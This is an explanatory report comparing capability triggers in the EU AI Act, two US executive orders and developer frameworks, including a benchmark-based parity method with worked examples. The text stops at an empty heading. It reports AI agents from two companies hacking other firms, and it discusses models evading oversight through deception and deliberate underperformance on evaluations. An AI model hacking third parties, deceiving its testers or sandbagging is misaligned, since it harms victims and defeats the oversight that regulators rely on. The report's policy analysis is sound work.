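# Dangerous-capability triggers in US law and AI developers' frameworks, compared with the EU's systemic-risk test

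## What a capability trigger does and how the EU test is written

A capability trigger is a rule that imposes a duty when an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do a certain thing, or when the law presumes that it can. Public authorities in the European Union (EU) and the United States have adopted such rules for the most advanced AI models, and several developers of those models have written their own. The EU uses a general parity test, which compares a model's overall capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Two US executive orders and the developers' frameworks contain hazard-specific triggers, which depend on whether a model has a particular dangerous capability, such as helping someone make biological weapons. California and New York combine a measure of the computation used to develop a model with a list of harms.

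These rules matter most shortly before a company releases a new model, when they must determine whether the company has extra duties, such as running safety tests, reporting to a regulator or holding the model back until it has better safeguards. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of part of the explanatory text to the EU's AI Act, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. A rule that applies before release therefore has to rely on something that a company or a regulator can observe early.

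### Compute, general-purpose models and benchmarks

The earliest available measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation with numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A developer can estimate the total before training starts because it has to plan and pay for the hardware. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but only roughly, and recital 111 describes compute as one of several approximations. Under the same recital, the count includes all work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data), generating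 synthetic data, and fine-tuning, which adapts the model after pre-training.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. A program that only plays chess would not qualify. *Article 3*, a copy of the current text published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. The Act also distinguishes the model from the AI system built around it. A chatbot is a system, with an interface and other software, and the EU test classifies the language model inside it. The extra duties fall on the provider, the company that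 develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models. Some benchmarks test general abilities such as mathematics or programming, while others test a specific dangerous skill, such as breaking into a computer network. A high score in mathematics places a model near the front of the field but does not measure what harm the model could do.

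### Three jobs for a named danger

Rules on advanced AI name much the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, and the loss of human control over a model. A named danger can serve three different purposes in a rule, so the shared wording can be misleading.

A capability trigger can serve as a scope test, the part of a rule that determines which models or companies the rule covers. Under US Executive Order 14409, for example, a model is a covered frontier model if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Its other capabilities do not affect whether it is covered.

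A danger can instead determine what a covered company must assess, publish or prevent. California and New York law define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several named routes. These laws cover developers based on a compute threshold, whether or not their models pose such a risk, and then require them to address catastrophic risk.

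Finally, a danger can set an escalation threshold, a capability level at which a company already covered must add safeguards or hold back a model. A sample company framework from the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) sets tiers of risk based on what a model can do and ties safeguards to each tier. For instance, a company might commit to protecting a model more strongly against theft once it can give a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen.

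The effect of a measurement error depends on what the trigger does. If testers underrate a model's cyber skills under a scope test, the rule does not apply to the model at all. The same error at an escalation threshold means the company omits a safeguard, but it must still run its tests, submit its reports and meet its other duties.

### The EU text step by step

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 to 55, which cover the most capable models (see the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

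The test starts from Article 3(64), which, in the Future of Life Institute copy, defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve. The definition does not refer to danger or set a fixed level of performance. It also does not specify which capabilities count, how many models belong to the most advanced group or how close a model must come to match them, so any method for measuring parity has to settle these questions.

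Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three requirements, all of which must be met. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the maker of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. For example, a flaw in one widely used model can reappear in thousands of products. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

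Under Article 51(1), a model can enter the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in either of two ways. Point (a), as given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, covers a model that has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks. Point (b) covers a model that the Commission decides has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, taking into account criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Because point (b) also covers impact, a model with a very large number of users might qualify without being as capable as the leading models.

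Neither route requires anyone to show that the model poses a particular danger. In recital 111, the legislators reason that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting those risks. The label "with systemic risk" is therefore an inference from the model's capabilities. Unlike a hazard-specific scope test, the EU test lets the regulator demand testing for a danger without first having to prove that the danger exists. The drawback is that the class may include models that turn out to be harmless in every respect that the testing covers.

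Measuring a model against the frontier takes time and can lead to disputes, so Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand processors, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take just under twelve days of continuous running to complete that many operations.

Because the figure only creates a presumption, a provider above it may try to rebut the presumption, and an evaluation under point (a) or a Commission decision under point (b) can still bring a model below it into the class. The compute count is the part of the test that a provider can apply alone and in advance. Under Article 52(1), in the text of Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition in point (a), or of learning that it will meet it. A company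 that has planned a large training run may therefore have to notify before the run is over. If it does not notify and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model itself.

The 10^25 FLOP shortcut can stop matching the definition, because the definition follows the frontier while the shortcut is a fixed number. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code raised this problem in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Article 51(3) makes the Commission responsible for amending the threshold when necessary.

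### What classification brings

Every provider of a general-purpose model owes some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy, although some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation. Classification adds four more under Article 55, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The provider must:

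- evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
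- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the provider should carry out the evaluations particularly before the model first reaches the market, and should continue assessing risks afterwards. A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

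The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described this statement as new in connection with actual incidents.

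Those incidents involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Drawing on press reports, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI must remain under human direction* that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after the two companies' agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in such a case.

### Where the EU names dangers

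The EU names dangers at a later stage than the scope test. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists many, including lower barriers to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. But a recital explains a law, and this one adds no condition to Article 51.

The list takes a more practical form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way for providers to meet their duties. The Code is voluntary, and under the objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, so a company arrives at it after classification. Signatories first search broadly for risks that their model could pose, with prompts that range from major accidents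 to privacy and the concentration of power. Whatever that search turns up, they must also assess four "specified systemic risks":

- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to acquire them.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
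- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

For each risk, signatories test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The Future of Life Institute copy of the chapter lists question sets, simulations, adversarial testing and human uplift studies as possible methods. Uplift studies measure how much more a person can achieve towards a harmful end with the model than with other available tools.

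Signatories must then define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, though a company may add other factors. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but for other risks a company may use different criteria if tiers do not suit. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. It must leave a safety margin, partly because tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

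These tiers are escalation thresholds. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess it again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this cycle as continuing until every identified risk is acceptable. The Code leaves each company to propose and justify the capability level at which a tier begins, so two signatories could set different levels for biological weapons.

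Suppose a provider trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption applies and the provider notifies the Commission, although nobody has examined what the model can do in a cyberattack. If the provider has signed the Code, it then tests for that. If the model did poorly, it would be placed in a low tier for cyber offence and the provider would be spared some safeguards, but the model would remain in the systemic-risk class and the duties under Article 55 would continue. Under Executive Order 14409, a model is classified after its cyber test, and the same poor result would leave it outside the covered category.

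## General parity with the frontier as the EU's approach

The case for a general parity test starts with how hard it is to predict what a new model will do. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI safety summit of November 2023, a model's average performance over many tasks rises fairly predictably with more compute and data, but nobody can reliably tell beforehand which specific abilities it will gain. Users have often discovered such abilities only after release. A rule that lists dangers covers only those its drafters thought of. Under a general parity test, when an unlisted danger turns up, the provider of a leading model already has duties to look for risks and reduce them. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper on the draft AI Act, similarly argues that benchmarks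 can reflect risks that nobody knows about yet, so the Act should leave room for them.

Supporters can also argue that general capability is cheaper and safer to test than dangerous capability. A regulator needs specialist testers and sensitive information to establish that a model helps people make a biological weapon, and some of the experiments would be dangerous. A provider can establish general capability before release with exam questions and programming tasks that are free to download. The standard also rises with the leading models, so legislators do not have to pass a new law for each generation of models.

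*Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, from RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, supported a separate tier for frontier models because it would spare smaller providers the added burden. With only a handful of companies in the tier, legislators could also justify stricter duties. The main objection during the negotiations was that capability is not the same as risk. Google conceded that a less capable model may be more dangerous if someone uses it for a harmful purpose or releases it in a form that lets users remove its safety filters.

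### Where "match or exceed" came from

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks (Anthropic, 2023). Read literally, this covers only a model that is more capable than any existing one, so a rival's equally capable model would not qualify.

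The UK government widened the definition of frontier AI for its summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as very capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government said this built on definitions that companies and civil society groups already used. The word "match" extends the definition to any developer that catches up with the leaders.

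EU negotiators were then working on a different idea. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed one tier for "very capable foundation models", defined by computing power, and another for systems with many users. The European AI Forum, a nonprofit that represents European AI companies, rejected the definition in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), arguing that training compute does not correlate with capability. That was an overstatement. Google argued more narrowly that the correlation holds only while the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and it wanted any extra tier to depend on tests of a model's "comprehensive capabilities" instead.

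Negotiations broke down on 10 November after larger member states tried to withdraw the proposed approach, according to *EU AI Act update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). By then the proposed criteria included performance benchmarks as well as compute. The present definition of high-impact capabilities appears in a presidency note of 28 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The drafters explained in the text that the outputs of such models "may not be known and understood" when a company develops and releases them. The final definition no longer includes this argument that models may pose dangers nobody has listed.

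The same draft set the compute presumption at 10^26 FLOP. It also let models into the class separately if they had wide reach, which it presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered the compute figure to 10^25 and removed the separate route. It also moved the notification duty earlier, to when a provider knows that its model will meet the criteria. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that the number of business users had moved to an annex of criteria for individual decisions.

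The UK text was public at least four weeks before the Council's draft, and the key phrase is the same except that the EU version has "recorded in" where the UK had "present in". The EU drafters therefore probably took it from the UK definition or from a common source. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, linked the EU definition to the models that concern the Frontier Model Forum. She also called the Act's definitions tautological, because high-impact capabilities, the risks specific to them and systemic risk are defined in terms of one another. The Council's own press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), described a different standard, performance "well above the average", which a model could meet while still being far behind the leaders.

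### The method proposed for the Joint Research Centre

None of these texts explains how to measure parity. The compute presumption avoids the problem for a time, but Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, expected compute to become a poor proxy for risk, partly because of distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs and gets much of the larger model's ability with less compute. Their think tank, CERRE, received support for the paper from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

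The most detailed answer so far comes from *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study combines the results of several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's score. It does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

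The first step is to choose benchmarks. Each should measure general capabilities or add a skill that the others leave out. It should be widely accepted (one suggested sign is more than 100 citations), publicly available, not yet saturated and cheap to run. As a rough limit, the authors suggested $1,000 in fees or three days' work by one skilled person. They proposed six benchmarks and tried out four of them on 33 models in early 2025.

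| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer knowledge questions with ten options each | 81% |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 72% |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 95% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 97% |
| SWE-Bench-verified (50 of 500 tasks) | Repair faults in real software, working as an agent | Not run |
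| MLE-Bench (a "lite" subset) | Carry out machine-learning engineering, working as an agent | Not run |

Everyone then has to run the tests the same way. For the question sets, the model reasons in writing before it answers and receives no worked examples. Testers average three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, where they use one. For the two agent benchmarks, the model gets a standard set of tools for running commands and editing code.

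The regulator enters the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It then standardises each column by subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing the result by the column's spread, which measures how far apart the models' scores typically are. A five-point lead then counts for more on a benchmark where most models score about the same.

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many measurements in a few. Each model is a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores. PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, and a model's position along that direction is its score on the first principal component. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this component as general capability. In their trial it accounted for 69% of the variation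 among the models. The next two components accounted for 18% and 6%, so a single score leaves out a fair amount of the difference between models.

If x is a model's result on a benchmark, m the column's average, s its spread and c the weight from the PCA, the model's score is the sum of c × (x − m) / s over all benchmarks. Because m, s and c stay fixed between revisions, this reduces to a formula that a provider can fill in. With results written as fractions, the trial gave:

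Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores about zero. The four weights were nearly equal before the division by s. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it were closest together.

The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator regards as on the border of the class. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example. It also suggests testing in stages to save money. A model that scored less than 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The thresholds at the next stage would be 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that passed would be tested on the remaining, more expensive benchmarks.

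The regulator would revise the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months. When the cut-off rose, a model that had been just above it could leave the class without being changed.

### Three invented models

Suppose three providers report the following results, and the regulator uses the formula above with GPT-4o as the reference model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | High-impact capabilities (0.99 or more)? |
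|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 2.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.08 | Yes |
| C | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.32 | No |

For model B, the four products, in the order of the table's columns, are 1.87, 1.37, 1.38 and 1.70. They add up to about 6.33, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.08. Under the staged procedure, the provider of model C could have stopped after the second stage, because C misses both bars there.

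Model B is a close case. GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 in the trial. B scored lower on three of the four benchmarks, but its mathematics score raises its weighted sum enough to place it in the class. Classifying models by a weighted sum presupposes an answer to the legal question of whether B matches GPT-4o in the Act's sense.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offered a simpler version, which puts all results on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them with roughly equal weights. It would give the same verdicts here, with B averaging 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.64. They thought this version would lose very little accuracy and be easier for most people to understand.

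### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. The proposal counts a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. The maximum may be lower than 100% if some official answers are wrong, and the regulator could adjust for that.

In the first half of 2025, the proposal described HumanEval as plausibly saturated and MMLU-Pro as possibly close to it, while GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 still had room for higher scores. The best model in the trial already scored 95% on MATH-level-5, and models have improved greatly since. By late 2026 it is reasonable to treat HumanEval and MATH-level-5 as saturated, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond as probably too close to their ceilings to separate the leading models. The proposal does not assess whether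 the two agent benchmarks are saturated, but SWE-Bench-verified probably has the same problem, because models have become much better at programming.

Saturation weakens the method at the top of the scale, where the legal test applies. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of 4.90. If the reference model had 97% on each, it would score 4.60, and no model could beat it by more than 0.30. By comparison, the best model in the 2025 trial was 2.11 ahead of GPT-4o. Smaller or older models that also reached 97% would count as matching the frontier even if they were far behind on harder work, so the class would fill up with models that are not among the most advanced.

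Removing weaker models from the table would not help. The remaining results on a saturated benchmark would be almost identical, and dividing by their tiny spread would turn a difference of one or two questions into a large difference in the score. The paper calls for a wide range of models in the table, which avoids this distortion but leaves the leading models' scores close together.

Their remedy is for the regulator to replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones at each six-monthly revision. The selection criteria make this difficult, because benchmarks collect citations over time while models get better at them. Of the benchmarks whose figures the authors gave, HumanEval had the most citations, 5,561 by July 2025, and was also the most likely to be saturated. A new and difficult benchmark may have few citations, cost more than $1,000 to run or keep its questions secret so that developers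 cannot train on them. The authors left the regulator some discretion over acceptance and cost, and suggested that it could hold hidden tests. But a provider cannot run a hidden test by itself, so the regulator would have to do more of the testing.

### Objections and the authors' replies

Whoever chooses the benchmarks influences which models rank highest. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed that a multidisciplinary expert group oversee the choice, and argued that the exact selection has little effect on the ranking. When they removed one benchmark at a time, the order changed for 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs among the 33 models. When they removed two, it changed for 31 to 53 pairs.

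This is good evidence that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, though the paper describes the analysis as preliminary. It is weaker evidence about the cut-off. The 33 models ranged from Meta's old Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini, and models so far apart are easy to rank. Mistral Large missed the cut-off by only 0.05. Random errors of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark, the smallest amount of noise tested, would typically move a model's score by about 0.13, so chance could determine whether a model near the cut-off meets it.

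A larger error in the trial came from the test procedure. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length, kept reaching its text limit before answering, and it finished 31st of 33. The authors acknowledge this fault. If a regulator had relied on that result, a capable model would have stayed outside the class by accident.

A provider could also deliberately produce a low score by training the model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks or testing it in a way that does not bring out its full ability. The authors reply that a low score would damage the provider's reputation, since customers use the same benchmarks to compare models. They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same method, the regulator's figure would replace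 the provider's.

The regulator's check is the strongest of these replies, provided that the regulator has access to the model and the staff to test it. Reputation gives little protection near the cut-off, because Model B could escape the class by losing three percentage points on GPQA-diamond, and few customers would notice. Detailed instructions leave less room for manipulation in the question sets, but the paper acknowledges that a provider could more easily lower its score on purpose in the agent tests, where results depend on the tools around the model.

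The choice of reference model matters more than any of this. The paper says that the method works with any reference and leaves the choice to the enforcement authority, on legal, policy and risk grounds. It calls its own use of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggests that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. At each revision, the cut-off should separate the least capable of the "most advanced" models from the best of the rest. The calculation cannot determine which models are the most advanced, so the regulator must decide that first. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models in the trial would be in the class. With o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scored 2.79, only two would remain, and the invented model A would also drop out.

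## Covered models defined by their dangers in two US executive orders

The alternative to a parity test is to make dangerous capability part of the scope test. Duties then apply only to models that can do the harm. A company whose model translates well but is no use to an attacker does not have to pay for safety tests that would find nothing. A weaker model with one dangerous skill is covered even if its mathematics scores are low. Developers also have a reason to build models without the dangerous skill, for example by leaving certain research on pathogens out of the training data. Under a parity test, doing so would not exempt a model.

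A model's dangerous capabilities are also more stable than its ranking. Under the method Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, a model can leave the class even if nobody has changed it. If that model could help a novice produce a pathogen in January, it probably still can in July, so a hazard-specific scope test would keep it covered.

Two US executive orders define covered models by their dangers. Under such a definition, somebody has to test a model for the danger before anyone knows whether the duties apply, but testing is usually one of the duties. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with this problem by using training compute in place of a test. Donald Trump's order of June 2026 instead relies on developers to bring their models to the government.

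### The dual-use foundation model

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concerned "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that companies can adapt to many purposes, and "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. To meet the definition, a model had to:

- learn from broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which it predicts missing parts of the data and does not need people to label examples;
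- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

Only the last condition concerns danger. The others describe a large general-purpose model, so on this wording a small specialised model fell outside the definition however harmful it was. The order therefore lacked one advantage of a hazard-specific scope test, which is that it can cover dangerous models regardless of their size or generality.

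The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The words "such as by" introduce these examples, so a model could have qualified by posing another serious risk. That partly answers the objection that a list covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, but developers could not tell from the text which other dangers counted.

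Each example needs a different test. For weapons, testers have to measure how much the model helps non-experts. For cyberattack, they can have the model attack real or realistic software and count its successes. Evasion of control is the hardest to test, because a model that deceives its overseers may also deceive its testers. The order set no threshold for any of them, so whoever applied the definition had to decide what "substantially", "powerful" and "high levels of performance" meant.

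The definition also covered a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, for example by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples or connecting it to tools for running code. Testing only the model as the developer shipped it would miss what it could do after such changes. This rule matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. But the order did not say how much money, time or skill a modification could require and still count as easy. A modification that costs $500 would presumably qualify, and one that needs a new training run on thousands of processors would not, but many modifications fall between the two.

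The definition also applied even if the developer gave the model to users with technical safeguards against misuse. Refusing every request for working attack code, for example, did not exempt a model that could write it. The drafters thus separated what a model can do from how well its developer has contained it. The developer's safeguards belonged in its report to the government, but they did not affect whether it had to report. Without this rule, a company could have escaped scrutiny by adding a filter that nobody outside had examined.

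### Compute in place of the danger

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or that had shown an intent to develop one, had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how it protected the training and weights against attack. It also had to report its red-teaming (adversarial testing) results and the safety measures it had taken.

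The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list only partly matches the dangers in the definition, which determined which models the order covered. The list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and adds self-replication.

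Because a company planning a training run has no model to test yet, the order directed the Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting and set compute thresholds to apply until the Secretary did so. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. Both integer and floating-point operations counted, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by changing the type of arithmetic.

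The general compute threshold was ten times the EU's, and the biological one was a hundredth of the EU's. Only the biological threshold reflected a particular danger. It also fit the definition poorly, since a model trained on genetic sequences may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and can hardly be used across a wide range of contexts. Whether a scope test should include such models depends on how closely danger follows general capability.

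The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that rate, such a cluster would take just under twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for training runs.

Another part of the order also used compute in place of a named danger. US cloud companies were to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the Secretary defined those capabilities, the order treated any model as having them, without requiring a test, if training it took more than 10^26 operations and a cluster of the size just described.

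The order that defined models by their dangers in practice used a compute threshold, higher than the EU's, to decide who had to report. Two hypothetical cases show how far this interim threshold could depart from the definition. A general model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations that was very good at breaking into networks would fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its developer would have nothing to report because the model is below the threshold. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to report even if the model did poorly in tests for all three dangers. The EU presumption would place both models in the systemic-risk class.

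In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter, again with a trigger of 10^26 operations. The bureau had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump took office and rescinded Biden's entire order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the roughly fifteen months that Biden's order lasted, the three dangers never determined whether a company had to report.

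The definition still guided the Secretary on what any later technical conditions were meant to capture, and NIST on what to test for. The order also directed the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. With a few more years, the government might have replaced the compute figure with test results.

### Claude Mythos Preview

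A federal definition of covered models again included a danger because of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Previewed in April 2026, it could detect highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a model helps people who repair software, but it also cuts the time an attacker needs. Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears (Associated Press, 2026), though no federal rule required it to. The company had judged this one capability too dangerous for general release, whatever the model's other skills.

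*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the executive order directly to this announcement. The order mentions no model or company, but the explanation fits its contents. Cyber capability is the only danger in its scope test, and most of its other provisions concern defending computer networks.

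Trump was due to sign a broader version in May but postponed it. According to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE, the draft called on developers to give the government access to covered models up to 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days.

### A classified threshold and voluntary access

Section 3 of the new order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others. Officials share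 the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The same section called for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can work together to select these partners, who will get the model early. Because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, the public may wait longer than 30 days.

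Officials might want to identify covered models so that defenders can use them, as well as to guard against their use by attackers. Under the order, CISA was to help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The trusted partners are meant to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model.

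The order contains no duty to test, report or add safeguards. It also provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This prevents officials from reading section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the arrangement could give agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive uses before its release, and might help them discover flaws or routes to abuse earlier. Developers that take part might work more closely with defence and civilian agencies, though they could also face more probing questions about how they built their models. But major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to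 find the problems. The government would also gather sensitive details about dangerous models in one place, which could attract attackers.

NIST already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major models before and after release, but the Research Service noted that these did not include every frontier developer. The 2026 order added a category of model, with a threshold that a security agency sets by testing. This is closer to a hazard-specific scope test than anything in the 2023 order, because a measurement of the danger itself is supposed to determine which models are covered.

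### The June directive to Anthropic

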